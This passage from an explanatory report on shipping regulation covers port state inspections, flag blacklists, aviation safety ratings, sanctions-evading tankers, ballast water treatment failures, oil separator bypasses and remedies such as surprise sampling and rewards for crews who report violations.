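A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. If readings followed a bell curve, this would move an average plant from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile of pollution. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and accurate reports would expose them.

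The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What would be different at sea

Gujarat had one regulator with authority over both the plants and the auditors. It could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and a plant could not avoid this by registering in another state. If one flag state began assigning classification societies at random, owners who objected could move their ships to another registry. Several large registries would therefore have to adopt the change together, or major ports would have to require it.

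Someone would also have to run the central fund. In the experiment the researchers raised the money, but a permanent scheme for ships could charge every owner a fee and pay the surveyors from it. Random assignment would also have a drawback, because a society that has followed a ship for 15 years knows its old repairs and weak points, and a newly assigned society would have to learn them.

Measurements are also harder to repeat on ships. Half of the repeat visits in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit, at the same plant. In ten days a ship may have crossed an ocean and filled its tanks with different water, so a bad second result would not prove that the first tester lied.

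Shipping has some protections against lenient certifiers. Under the leading classification societies' own rules, a society that takes over a ship must obtain its survey record from the previous one, so an owner can't easily avoid unfinished repairs by switching societies. Flag states are supposed to audit the societies they authorise. Port authorities publish societies' detention records, which gives a society whose ships are often detained a bad reputation.

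Courts have been inconsistent in holding certifiers responsible for oil spills. French courts convicted RINA, the Italian society that had certified the Erika, for its part in that ship's spill. Spain sued ABS, which had certified the Prestige, in the United States and lost.

Audits of the certifiers and the threat of losing authorisation resemble the safeguards that had already failed in Gujarat. Inspection by a foreign port is more like the repeat visits, since the owner doesn't choose the inspector. However, port inspectors usually start by checking the certificate and may never sample the water. Flag states could come closer to the experiment by paying a second laboratory to repeat a random fifth of commissioning tests on the spot. But Duflo and colleagues argue that repeat checks provide only weak incentives if clients still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency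 continue to attract business.

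## Inspection in foreign ports and refusal of access

An owner can choose a ship's registry, its classification society and often the firm that tests its equipment, but not the official who inspects the ship in a foreign port. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) traces modern port state control to an agreement that eight North Sea states signed in The Hague in 1978. Nine regional agreements, most of them called memoranda of understanding (MoUs), now cover almost every maritime country, and the United States runs its own system.

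### Why a port can set conditions

A state's sovereignty over its ports lets it decide who may enter them. Ringbom (2023), in *Vessel-Source Pollution*, explains that ships have no general right to enter foreign ports. Since a state may refuse entry altogether, it may also admit only ships that meet its conditions. The Convention on the Law of the Sea contains little about how far these conditions may go. General international law still forbids port states to discriminate or abuse their rights, and their penalties should be proportionate.

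Equipment rules are easier to defend on territorial grounds than rules about conduct. A tanker without a double hull still lacks one in port, so the violation takes place on the port state's own territory. A rule about what the crew did in mid-ocean reaches beyond that territory. From 2001, for example, Australia required ships to exchange their ballast water on the high seas before arriving, though it later brought this rule into line with the international rules.

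Ringbom finds this paradoxical, because equipment rules restrict shipping more than conduct rules do. A crew can't add a second hull for one voyage the way it can change its conduct. Courts have also disagreed. In the late 1990s a New Zealand court overturned the conviction of a yachtsman who had left port in a foreign-registered boat without the radio and emergency beacon that New Zealand required. Most lawyers still accept that port states may impose equipment rules, even ones stricter than the international standard, unless a treaty forbids it.

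The ballast water convention's rule against favouring the ships of non-parties also appears in MARPOL and several other shipping treaties. An owner therefore gains little by registering a ship in a country that has not joined. In the earlier example with 100 states, outsiders would lose most of their advantage if their ships still needed the equipment to enter members' ports. The rule probably helps explain why, by June 2021, states with 99 per cent of the world's tonnage had accepted MARPOL's rules on oil.

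### From risk score to ban

Port states have too few inspectors to board every ship, so they give each ship a risk score. The Paris MoU, which covers Europe and Canada, introduced its current system in 2011. Mejia and colleagues list the criteria as the ship's type, age, flag, classification society and operating company, plus its deficiencies and detentions over the previous 36 months. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, while a low-risk ship may go two years or more without one. Owners who comply therefore save time on inspections as well as avoiding penalties.

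On board, the inspector reads the certificates and looks round the ship. If the certificates are valid, MARPOL normally requires the inspection to stop there. The inspector may examine the equipment more fully only with "clear grounds" for believing that the ship does not match its certificates. An expired certificate, a badly corroded deck, a complaint from the crew or an officer who cannot operate the equipment may be enough. This rule saves time in port, but it also protects owners whose faulty equipment looks sound.

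Most faults do not lead to detention. In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 inspections and detained ships in 688, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The owner usually corrects lesser faults before sailing or by an agreed date. Inspectors detain a ship if it falls so far short of treaty requirements that it would endanger the people on board or pose an unreasonable threat to the sea. If the port cannot do the repairs, it may let the ship sail to a named repair yard. MARPOL entitles an owner to compensation for undue detention, which gives inspectors a reason to be careful.

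The authorities then publish the result under the ship's name. The Tokyo MOU, which covers Asia and the Pacific, also publishes a monthly list of ships detained at least three times in the previous twelve months. The 2025 lists contained 52 different ships, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* (2026). At the start of 2026, the Tokyo MOU also began publishing lists of the best and worst companies, so that an owner cannot escape a bad record by selling one ship.

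The last step is refusal of access, or a ban. Under the Paris rules, a ship from a poorly rated flag can be banned from the whole region after a third detention within two or three years. A first ban lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer. Of the 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 followed a ship's failure to go to the agreed repair yard, and one followed a ship's leaving port while detained.

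The Paris MoU rates flags by comparing their detentions with a yardstick of 7 per cent, allowing a margin for chance. A flag with *N* inspections over three years goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*).

A flag goes on the white list if its detentions fall below the same expression with both plus signs changed to minus. Flags in between go on the grey list.

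Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections and 44 detentions between 2023 and 2025. The black-list limit for that many inspections was 15 detentions. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections and 338 detentions, below the white-list limit of 369, so Panama is on the white list even though its detention rate of 5.9 per cent is above the regional average of about 4 per cent. A place on the white list is weak evidence that a registry supervises its ships well. The Paris and Tokyo authorities plan to introduce the same new method, in July 2027 and January 2028 respectively.

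### Sharing inspectors and records

Regional agreements make a strict port less likely to lose cargo to a lenient neighbour, because members share the inspection work, follow common guidelines and enforce each other's bans. Members also share records, so a detention in Spain raises the ship's risk score in Poland.

| Agreement | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
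| Paris MoU | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |
| Tokyo MOU | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% |
| Black Sea MoU | 5,117 | about 347 | 6.78% |

The Tokyo total was a record, and inspectors there boarded 66 per cent of the ships that visited the region. The Black Sea rate was the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A high rate can mean that ships are worse, inspectors are stricter or inspectors have become better at choosing bad ships to inspect, so the table cannot show which region enforces best.

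Members of the same agreement can differ just as much. China carried out 28 per cent of the Tokyo MOU's inspections. CNSS's *2025 China Port State Control Data Analysis Annual Report Officially Released* (2026) reports 690 detentions from 9,892 initial inspections, a rate of 7 per cent. If these figures are comparable with the Tokyo totals, the other members together detained ships in about 2.2 per cent of their inspections.

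This does not prove that Chinese inspectors are three times as strict. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) attributes differences between authorities mainly to the kinds of ships that called at their ports. The ship's age contributed 40 per cent to the explanation of detentions, the classification society 31 per cent and the place of inspection 17 per cent. However, the study predates the current figures, and the 17 per cent contribution from place still gives owners some reason to prefer lenient ports.

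The Paris and Tokyo authorities run joint campaigns in which inspectors ask every ship the same questions about one subject, such as ballast water in 2025. However, the direct link between their databases is suspended. The Tokyo database is in Moscow. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, but Russia remains a full member of the Tokyo MOU. Tokyo members have been working on a backup for the database.

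### Do inspections improve ships?

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. They used Poisson count models to estimate how characteristics such as a ship's age or flag affect its number of deficiencies. In 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported deficiencies was 63 per cent lower than at the previous inspection.

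Some of this improvement could come from how inspectors choose ships. Suppose each ship's condition never changes, but inspectors find two faults on a lenient day and six on a strict one, or four on average. If they return only to ships on which they found six, they will find an average of four on the second visit, so reported faults will fall by a third without any repairs. The worst ships may also avoid Sweden after a bad inspection and so never appear among the repeat visits.

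Selection can also hide a benefit of inspection. If inspectors board the most dangerous ships, those ships may later have more accidents than uninspected ones, even if every inspection makes a ship safer. A convincing test would be to send inspectors to some ships at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors, and compare the accidents of inspected and uninspected ships over several years.

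Mejia and colleagues studied which faults persist across 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2009. More than 60 per cent of ships with deficiencies had fewer at their next inspection. But a ship with a fault in its safety or fire equipment was about 17 percentage points more likely to have the same type of fault next time, after allowing for age and ship type. For certificate faults, the increase was only 6 points. Owners apparently correct paperwork more readily than hardware, perhaps because it costs less. The researchers also suspect that some owners leave a fault unrepaired when it is unlikely to lead to detention.

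Fewer accidents would be better evidence than fewer reported faults. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of casualty records. It found a measurable effect on the probability of very serious casualties, but not of serious or less serious ones. Effects on accidents are hard to measure because accidents are rare and have many causes, and there is no record of those that inspections prevented.

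Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. TradeWinds reports research showing that more than 70 per cent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port state inspection that year. Some may have been safe ships with bad luck, and the pandemic had reduced inspections. But the researchers estimate that better use of accident data could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. The present risk scores rely heavily on past detentions, so they predict detentions better than accidents.

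The evidence that inspection gets reported faults corrected is fairly good, even if 63 per cent overstates the effect. The evidence on accidents is weaker. Neither shows whether the threat of inspection makes owners buy expensive equipment.

### When detention is cheaper than the equipment

Suppose an owner can put off a $1.5 million retrofit for a year. At 8 per cent interest, the delay is worth $120,000. If inspectors detain the ship for five days and it would have earned $30,000 a day, the owner loses $150,000. With *p* as the yearly chance of detention, delay pays if

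*p* × $150,000 < $120,000, so *p* < 80 per cent.

Few ships face a chance that high. Even if the Tokyo inspectors, who boarded 66 per cent of visiting ships in 2025, had noticed missing equipment every time and detained each ship once, the expected loss would have been only $99,000. The average owner would still have gained by waiting.

A port can make delay less attractive by holding the ship until the equipment is on board. The owner then loses the rest of the year's delay and has to pay for a rushed installation far from the usual yard. But a port that doesn't want a ship blocking a berth for weeks can let it leave for a repair yard instead.

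If the chance of detention is 10 per cent, delaying compliance is profitable unless being detained costs the owner at least $1.2 million. Five days in port would cost only $150,000. The other $1.05 million equals 35 days' earnings, which the owner could easily lose if a charterer reads the published record and hires another ship. A three-month ban would cost about $2.7 million, or half that if the ship could replace half its earnings elsewhere. But the Paris MoU imposed only 19 bans in 2025, one for every 36 detentions, so bans mainly threaten owners whose ships already have a bad record.

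*On ship Detentions* (2023) finds that detentions rise with economic activity in shipping, and suggests that owners may take more risks in a boom to avoid missing high earnings. When rates are high, owners lose more income for each day a ship is detained, but also for each day it is in the repair yard, so they may still put off repairs.

If rates double to $60,000 a day and the retrofit takes two weeks outside the ship's normal docking schedule, doing it now costs $840,000 in lost earnings. If the owner waits a year for rates to fall back, it costs $420,000. With the interest, waiting gains $540,000, which is more than the $300,000 cost of a five-day detention, so delay would pay even if detention were certain.

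### Aviation: judging the supervising state

Port inspectors check individual ships and use the results to rate the flag state. Aviation authorities also inspect foreign aircraft on the ground, but they put more weight on whether an airline's home government can supervise the airline. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, states must recognise each other's certificates only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Other states can therefore challenge a certificate from a government without competent inspectors.

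ICAO has audited national authorities since the late 1990s. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate laws, trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting faults. ICAO publishes a score, but it cannot ground airlines. IMO also audits its members, and a ship can qualify for the Paris MoU's low-risk category only if its flag state is on the white list and IMO has audited it.

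The United States began its own assessments in 1992. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under a shared code. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market, no matter how well they maintained their aircraft.

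Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of airlines banned from its airspace. When it distrusts a national aviation authority, it can ban every airline that authority certifies, as it did with Indonesia in 2007. ICAO's safety audit score for Indonesia rose from about 45 per cent in 2014 to about 80 per cent in 2017, and the EU removed the last Indonesian airlines from its list in 2018.

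No Indonesian airline was flying to Europe when the ban began, so the threat of lost flights cannot fully explain Indonesia's reforms. The damage to the country's reputation may have mattered more. The ban's effect also cannot be determined from this one case, because Indonesia had also suffered several crashes and an FAA downgrade, and most of the improvement came many years later. Four months after the EU lifted the ban, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Investigators blamed the aircraft's design and failures by the airline. An audit of the national authority could not be expected to prevent all such problems.

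Rating the state gives good airlines a reason to press their government for better supervision, but it also punishes them for failures they did not cause. The method works better in aviation than it would at sea. Agreements on air routes usually require an airline to be owned by nationals of the country that licenses it, so an airline cannot easily change its nationality, whereas a shipowner can reflag a ship within days.

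### Lax registries and false flags

The ten flags on the Paris black list accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections in 2025 but 20 per cent of detentions. Inspectors detained Cameroon's ships in 34 per cent of inspections and Tanzania's in 28 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for Denmark's and Norway's. Owners who choose a black-listed flag may save on fees and repairs, but inspectors board their ships more often.

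An owner can respond by changing the ship's flag or classification society, which Mejia and colleagues call "flag- and class-hopping". This improves the parts of the risk score that depend on the registry and the society. The ship's own detentions stay on its record, because every large ship keeps the same IMO number for life.

Some owners now sail their ships without a real registration, using certificates from fraudulent registries or claiming the flag of a country that never registered the ship. Tokyo MOU members discussed the growing number of such ships in October 2025 and agreed to consider measures against them. A false flag is a clear violation for a port inspector, but it also means there is no flag state to notify and no government that will make the owner do the repairs.

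### Ships that stay away

Refusal of access does not deter ships that never seek to enter the ports that impose it. The shadow fleet consists mostly of old tankers that carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil in defiance of sanctions. The Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025) describes how they avoid Western ports, sailing straight to the buyer or transferring oil to another ship at sea. Many have insurance that would probably pay nothing after a spill. One of them, the Pablo, exploded off Malaysia in May 2023 and leaked oil into local waters.

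Estimates of the shadow fleet's size made in 2025 ranged from about 600 tankers to well over 1,000. They differ partly because some analysts count only ships that carry Russian oil, while others include any tanker with a hidden owner or doubtful insurance. Even the low figure is more than 30 times the number of ships that the Paris MoU banned that year. The Paris MoU acknowledges that ships which pass its members' coasts without calling at a port fall outside its inspection system.

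Governments have mainly responded by listing individual ships. The European Union had listed 557 by late October 2025 and nearly 600 by the end of the year. It bars them from its ports and forbids European companies to insure or service them. The port ban has little effect on ships that don't use European ports, but the listing can still hurt their owners if banks, registries or buyers in other countries refuse to deal with the ships. Panama, for example, has removed sanctioned ships from its registry, and in 2025 it said it would stop registering tankers more than 15 years old. Some of the ships it removes may move to a worse registry or a false one.

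Northern European states have also begun to ask passing tankers for proof of insurance. The Atlantic Council proposes that groups of coastal states adopt stricter pollution and insurance rules for their own waters. But states have less legal authority over passing ships than over ships entering their ports. Ringbom explains that a coastal state may impose design and equipment rules on ships passing through its territorial sea only if those rules follow generally accepted international standards. Denmark could refuse a tanker entry to Copenhagen for lacking a new device that those standards don't require, but could not stop it from sailing past for that reason.

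A false flag weakens a ship's legal protection, because the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel without nationality. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker Kiwala, which was sailing without a valid flag. Inspectors found dozens of faults, and Estonia released the ship about two weeks later, after the owner had registered it and dealt with the faults. In May, when the Estonian navy tried to stop another tanker, the Jaguar, Russia sent a fighter jet that briefly entered Estonian airspace, and the tanker sailed on to Russian waters.

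## Equipment that is installed but does not work

The shadow fleet avoids ports that would inspect it, but most ships have to call at such ports, and nearly all of those ships now carry an approved ballast water management system. Many of these systems do not clean the water well enough. When scientists tested discharges from ships in ordinary service, between a quarter and three-quarters exceeded the limit on living organisms, depending on who did the testing and how.

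### What port inspectors found

Several other regions joined the Paris and Tokyo authorities in an inspection campaign on ballast water from September to November 2025. In the Black Sea, inspectors completed 624 questionnaires. Where the questions applied, every ship had a valid certificate and an approved system, and 94.8 per cent had a working system. Inspectors detained 16 ships over ballast water.

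Other regions detained an even smaller share, according to the Med MoU (2026), which covers the Mediterranean, and the Tokyo MOU's *Preliminary Results of the CIC on Ballast Water Management, 2004* (2026).

| Region | Questionnaires | Detentions over ballast water | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 624 | 16 | 2.6% |
| Mediterranean | 1,213 | 20 | 1.6% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 6,930 | 30 | 0.4% |

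In West and Central Africa, inspectors found a valid certificate on all 601 ships that needed one, according to the Abuja MoU's *Report of the Concentrated Inspection Campaign (RCIC 2025)*.

On the Asia-Pacific questionnaire, inspectors recorded whether the system was "operational", which they can judge by reading the control panel and watching the crew start the system, without testing any water. Systems that did not operate were the most common fault in the Tokyo MOU campaign. Inspectors there recorded 475 ballast water faults in 1,983 inspections of Panamanian ships, or about 24 per 100 inspections. Of the 30 ships they detained, 26 already had a high-risk rating. Either the rating identifies badly maintained ships well, or inspectors look harder at ships they already distrust.

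### What was in the water

Nearly all failed tests involve the larger organisms, which are mostly tiny animals. The D-2 standard allows fewer than ten of these per cubic metre. Counts of smaller organisms and bacteria rarely exceed their limits.

| Tests | Over the limit | How the testers chose ships |
|---|---|---|
| Global TestNet, systems in service | 29–44% | Unclear |
| South Korea, 2019–2023 | 51 of 108 (47%) | Unclear |
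| Australia | 6 of 22 (27%) | Unclear |
| Pooled study, sampled during discharge | 37 of 84 (44%) | Ships volunteered |
| Pooled study, sampled in the tank | 67 of 88 (76%) | Compulsory at one Scottish port |
| Pooled study, commissioning tests | 5 of 50 (10%) | Newly installed systems |

Global TestNet, an association of testing organisations, gave IMO its figures in a paper for the October 2024 meeting (MEPC 82/INF.5). The paper also reported that 95 per cent of systems had passed their commissioning tests. SWZ Maritime's *Over 30% of installed BWTSs fail PSC inspections* (2024), an article supplied by the equipment manufacturer BIO-UV, describes the failures in Global TestNet's figures as failed port state inspections. That is misleading, because port inspectors seldom sample the water.

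The Korean and Australian results come from papers for the same meeting (MEPC 82/INF.11 and INF.40). MacIntyre (2025) summarises both in *Ballast water management systems in spotlight after issues* but does not say how either country chose its ships. If Korea tested ships it already suspected, 47 per cent would be too high for the whole fleet. The Australian sample is so small that, even if the ships were chosen at random, 6 failures in 22 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 48 per cent.

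The pooled study is more informative about how the selection of samples affects the failure rate. Researchers from several countries combined samples taken from 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Almost half exceeded the limit for larger organisms, a result that MarineLink's *Vessel Ballast Water Management* (2024) repeats. But that average includes commissioning tests on new equipment, and without them the failure rate rises to 60 per cent.

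Ships in service failed much more often at Scapa Flow in Orkney, where the port tests every ship that calls, than among ships whose owners volunteered. An owner who knows that a system is broken is unlikely to volunteer, so the volunteers' failure rate of 44 per cent may be too low. However, the Orkney scientists used a different method, taking water from the tank and preserving it before counting, which may have inflated their results. The 44 per cent matches the top of Global TestNet's range, so the two sets of data may overlap. The study found no improvement from year to year.

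The consultant Wei Chen and nine co-authors report an even starker contrast in the trade publication Riviera, where they write that 50 per cent of sampling events found water over the limit but only 1 per cent of 170,000 port inspections found a deficiency. They say the figures come from IMO's "experience-building phase", a period in which governments collect data on how the convention is working, and cite an IMO paper for the exercise (MEPC 78/4/1). The source of the 50 per cent figure is harder to check because the article supplies its references only on request. Most of the ten writers work for firms that treat or test water and would gain from the compulsory sampling they recommend.

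The 50 per cent is nevertheless close to the results of the other tests. The 1 per cent reflects how ordinary inspections are done more than the condition of the ships, because inspectors in Asia recorded far more ballast water faults once they were instructed to look for them during a campaign.

Commissioning tests make equipment look better than tests in service do, partly because owners prepare for them. *Technical considerations for sampling ballast water to determine compliance*, a policy brief from California, describes ships that clean their tanks first and fill them with water from the open ocean, where organisms are scarce. Chen and his co-authors, citing Global TestNet's paper, put the reduction at commissioning at only "1.2 log", which means that about 94 per cent of organisms were removed. A type approval test on land requires more than 99.99 per cent removal.

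### How much a failed test matters

The limit is so strict that a system can kill nearly all the organisms in the water and still fail. *Effectiveness of ballast water management systems in the Great Lakes* (Casas-Monroy, Deb and colleagues, 2025) compared water before and after treatment, using 11 pairs of samples from ten ships, chosen as the opportunity arose, in 2019 and 2022. Each pair consisted of a sample of harbour water taken as the ship pumped it in and a sample from the same tank taken at discharge, at least a day later.

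Four of the 11 discharges clearly exceeded the limit, and a fifth was marginal at 12 organisms per cubic metre. Yet every system had removed more than 98 per cent of the larger organisms. The worst discharge contained 803 organisms per cubic metre, 80 times the limit, but the harbour water had contained 107,577. That system removed 99.3 per cent and would have needed to remove 99.99 per cent to pass. Across all 11 pairs, the average fell from about 31,000 organisms per cubic metre to about 116.

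The share of ships that fail is therefore a poor measure of how many organisms reach the sea. Suppose untreated water contains 31,000 organisms per cubic metre, and compare two fleets:

- In one, 40 per cent of ships fail with 100 organisms per cubic metre and the rest pass with 5. The average is 43.
- In the other, 5 per cent of ships bypass treatment and discharge all 31,000, and the rest pass with 5. The average is about 1,555.

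The second fleet has an eighth as many violations but releases 36 times as many organisms. Regulators should worry most about ships whose systems do almost nothing. The Great Lakes study had none, but Global TestNet found some ships that discharged more organisms than they had taken in, according to The Maritime Executive's *Poor maintenance, crew training result in ballast water compliance failure*. The samples that failed at Scapa Flow had a median of about 4,200 organisms per cubic metre. Nobody had sampled the water those ships took in, so their systems may have removed most of the organisms or hardly any.

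The mandated treatment also has to work better than the ballast exchange it replaced. Exchanging 95 per cent of the ballast at sea, as under the older D-1 standard, would leave roughly 1,550 of the 31,000 harbour organisms if the water mixed evenly. Treatment that leaves 116 is about 13 times better, but ten Great Lakes ships are too few to show that this result is typical. Nine of them used ultraviolet light, so the study provides little evidence about chemical treatment.

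Exchanging ballast water may also have worked better than this arithmetic suggests, at least in fresh water, because salt water kills many of the freshwater organisms left in the tank. According to MarineLink, nobody has reported a new invasive species in the Great Lakes since ships began exchanging all their ballast before entering. Adding a $2 million treatment system may therefore help less there than elsewhere.

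Nobody has yet shown that the treatment rule has reduced invasions worldwide. A species can take years to become noticeable, and it may have arrived on a ship's hull or escaped from an aquarium. MarineLink describes a model of the port of Douala in Cameroon, which estimates that meeting the D-2 standard would cut the probability of an invasion there by at least 97 per cent. That estimate assumes ships comply, and many do not, so it does not measure the rule's current effect.

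### Why systems fail

Korea could not establish exactly why its 51 samples failed, but according to MacIntyre it found poorly trained crews on 20 of the ships, contaminated water on 13, difficult water on 11 and neglected maintenance on 7.

Global TestNet ranks contaminated tanks as the main cause. Untreated water can leak through a valve, remain in a pipe or lie in the mud at the bottom of a tank. Even a little can make a ship fail a test. If harbour water has 20,000 organisms per cubic metre, half a cubic metre left in a 1,000-cubic-metre tank adds ten organisms to every cubic metre, so the ship fails even if its system kills everything that passes through it. Organisms can also multiply in a tank that the crew rarely cleans. In the pooled study, contamination or leaking valves explained four of the five failed commissioning tests.

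**Training and maintenance.** Crews change often, and an officer may join a ship with an unfamiliar system and an unhelpful manual. Some officers do not know how long a chemical needs to work before the ship can discharge its ballast water. Slime on an ultraviolet lamp blocks the light, and spare parts may be weeks away. *Comparisons of interdisciplinary ballast water treatment systems and operational experiences from ships* (Bakalar, 2016) reports an early survey of 68 officers, which found that repairs and maintenance took up 9 per cent of the systems' operating time.

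In ballast water treatment systems, mud clogs filters and blocks ultraviolet light. A ship that takes on ballast while unloading in a muddy port may have to slow its intake or let water bypass the system. IMO accepts in its interim guidance that this will sometimes happen and sets out how the ship should clean up afterwards, for example by exchanging the water at sea and treating the replacement.

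**Deliberate bypass.** A crew can also use difficult water as an excuse to bypass the treatment system. If treatment would delay a ship by ten hours and the ship earns $20,000 a day, bypassing the system saves about $8,300. If authorities sample one discharge in a thousand, only a fine above $8.3 million would deter the crew. Governments adopted equipment rules for tankers partly to avoid this problem, but it recurs whenever a crew must choose on each voyage whether to use the equipment.

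Nobody knows how many bypasses are deliberate. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, told MarineLink that bypassing was still common in 2024 and blamed unsuitable machinery, missing spares and poor support from manufacturers. BIO-UV puts more of the blame on crews and dirty tanks. In IIMS's *One third of ballast water treatment systems fail PSC inspections*, BIO-UV's project manager says that a properly installed system removes 99.9 per cent of organisms. Both organisations have an interest in who gets the blame. The Great Lakes results suggest that BIO-UV's figure is achievable but show that it is not always enough.

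### Bypassed oil separators

Crews have been bypassing another piece of pollution equipment, the oily water separator, for much longer. Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room, and MARPOL requires larger ships to pass it through a separator that reduces the oil to 15 parts per million before discharge. Maintaining the separator and taking the leftover oil ashore cost money. Some engineers instead connect a "magic pipe" that carries the oily water straight overboard, then write false entries in the ship's oil record book. If they remove the pipe before reaching port, an inspector finds an approved separator and records that appear to be in order.

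In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess discovered a pipe used to discharge oily water illegally. He left the ship in Southampton and told the British authorities, who informed the US Coast Guard. The illegal discharges had begun in 2005. The ship's engineers had also run clean sea water through the monitoring equipment to create a false digital record of lawful discharges. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $40 million penalty.

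American law lets a court give up to half of the fine for a MARPOL offence to people whose information leads to a conviction. The engineer received about $1 million. In an earlier case against the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group, 12 crew members received $437,500 each.

Prosecutors usually charge the owner of a foreign ship with presenting a false record book to a Coast Guard inspector in an American port, because they have no jurisdiction over most discharges on the high seas. The inspector witnesses this offence, whereas nobody saw the discharge.

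### Transponders switched off

SOLAS rules that took full effect at the end of 2004 also require most large ships to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position. The signals help prevent collisions. The rules allow a captain to switch the transponder off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example by helping pirates find it. Some captains switch it off to hide illegal fishing or sanctioned oil.

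Global Fishing Watch, which tracks vessels by satellite, and its research partners identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of fishing vessels deliberately disabling their AIS transponders between 2017 and 2019. The resulting gaps in tracking hid up to 6 per cent of the vessels' activity.

A silent transponder is easier to notice than a bypassed separator, since anyone following the ship sees the signal disappear. Observers can then use satellite radar to look for the ship. But a gap in the signal does not prove an offence, because reception is patchy and the captain may have had a lawful reason for turning the transponder off. Some tankers now broadcast a false position instead, which is harder to notice than silence.

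### Remedies

Four remedies could raise the chance of catching equipment that does not work. They detect different faults.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise sampling | Trained samplers and a nearby laboratory | Illegal discharges, whatever the cause | Discharges between tests |
| Continuous monitoring | Sensors and calibration | Breakdowns and bypasses | Contaminated tanks, deceived sensors |
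| Tamper-evident logs | Software and storage | Altered or deleted records | False data entered at the start |
| Rewards for crew | A share of the fines | Deliberate, concealed violations | Faults the crew does not know about |

**Surprise sampling** is the only method that measures what the D-2 standard limits. It is laborious because the sampler has to collect at least a cubic metre of water, which typically takes 20 to 60 minutes, and a laboratory should count the organisms within six hours. *Technical considerations for sampling ballast water to determine compliance* (2024) advises samplers to contact the crew beforehand, because pipe fittings and discharge times vary. Advance notice removes some of the surprise, but this matters less for ballast water than for oil. Most systems treat the water as the ship takes it in, so a crew that bypassed the system in the last port cannot easily undo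 that after hearing from a sampler.

The cost of testing looks small compared with the price of the equipment. If a test costs $5,000, testing 40,000 ships once a year would cost $200 million. A $2 million system that lasts 20 years costs its owner about $204,000 a year at 8 per cent interest, so an annual test would add 2.5 per cent. If a ship discharges ballast 30 times a year and samplers test one discharge at random, the fine needed to deter the $8,300 bypass falls from $8.3 million to about $250,000.

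Governments have chosen less frequent tests. According to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*, the convention amendments they approved in spring 2026 would require biological tests at intermediate and renewal surveys, or about twice in five years. If a ship exceeds the limit in 40 per cent of its discharges, two tests would have a 64 per cent chance of catching it at least once, while five yearly tests would have a 92 per cent chance. The real gap is probably wider, because an owner who knows the survey date can clean the tanks first.

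Owners also have to face a penalty when their ships are caught. During the experience-building phase, IMO's approach has been not to penalise ships for failed tests. DNV expects this approach to end when the amendments enter into force, probably in spring 2028.

Continuous monitoring costs little once the sensors are on board. Approved systems already measure variables such as water flow, chlorine or ultraviolet light, and sending the readings ashore would let an authority detect a bypass without boarding the ship. But these sensors do not count organisms, and a ship can fail a discharge test while its control panel shows nothing wrong. Portable devices that estimate the number of living organisms are faster than a laboratory, but they can give false results if the user calibrates them badly.

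**Tamper-evident logs** protect readings after they are recorded. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone changes an old entry, the next code no longer matches. If the ship regularly sends the latest code ashore, the crew cannot rewrite the whole log undetected. This would stop an engineer from secretly editing the record of last week's discharge, but not from running clean sea water past the sensor, as the engineers on the Caribbean Princess did. Comparing the log with other records helps detect false readings. If a ship unloaded 30,000 tons of cargo, it must have taken on ballast somewhere, and if its treatment system used no electricity that day, the ballast was not treated then.

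Better records may not help much without independent checks. The United States once required ships to sample some of their own discharges and report the results, but Chen and his co-authors say widespread inconsistencies made the reports useless for enforcement.

Rewards work best when several people know about a violation and the penalty is large. They cost the government little, since the offender's fine pays for them. A crew member who reports an employer may never work at sea again, so the reward has to compensate for a lost career. For an engineer who earns $50,000 a year, a $1 million reward is 20 years' pay, but a $10,000 reward, half of a $20,000 fine, is hardly worth the risk. Rewards can tempt witnesses to delay reporting while they collect evidence of more violations. The American reward does not cover ballast water, which falls outside MARPOL.

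For oil separators, rewards are probably the best value, because the bypass is deliberate and someone on board had to build it. Ballast water needs sampling first, because the problems Korea listed can all occur without anyone deliberately breaking the rule, and a crew cannot report a leaking valve it does not know about.

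## Monitoring equipment inside a host state's facilities

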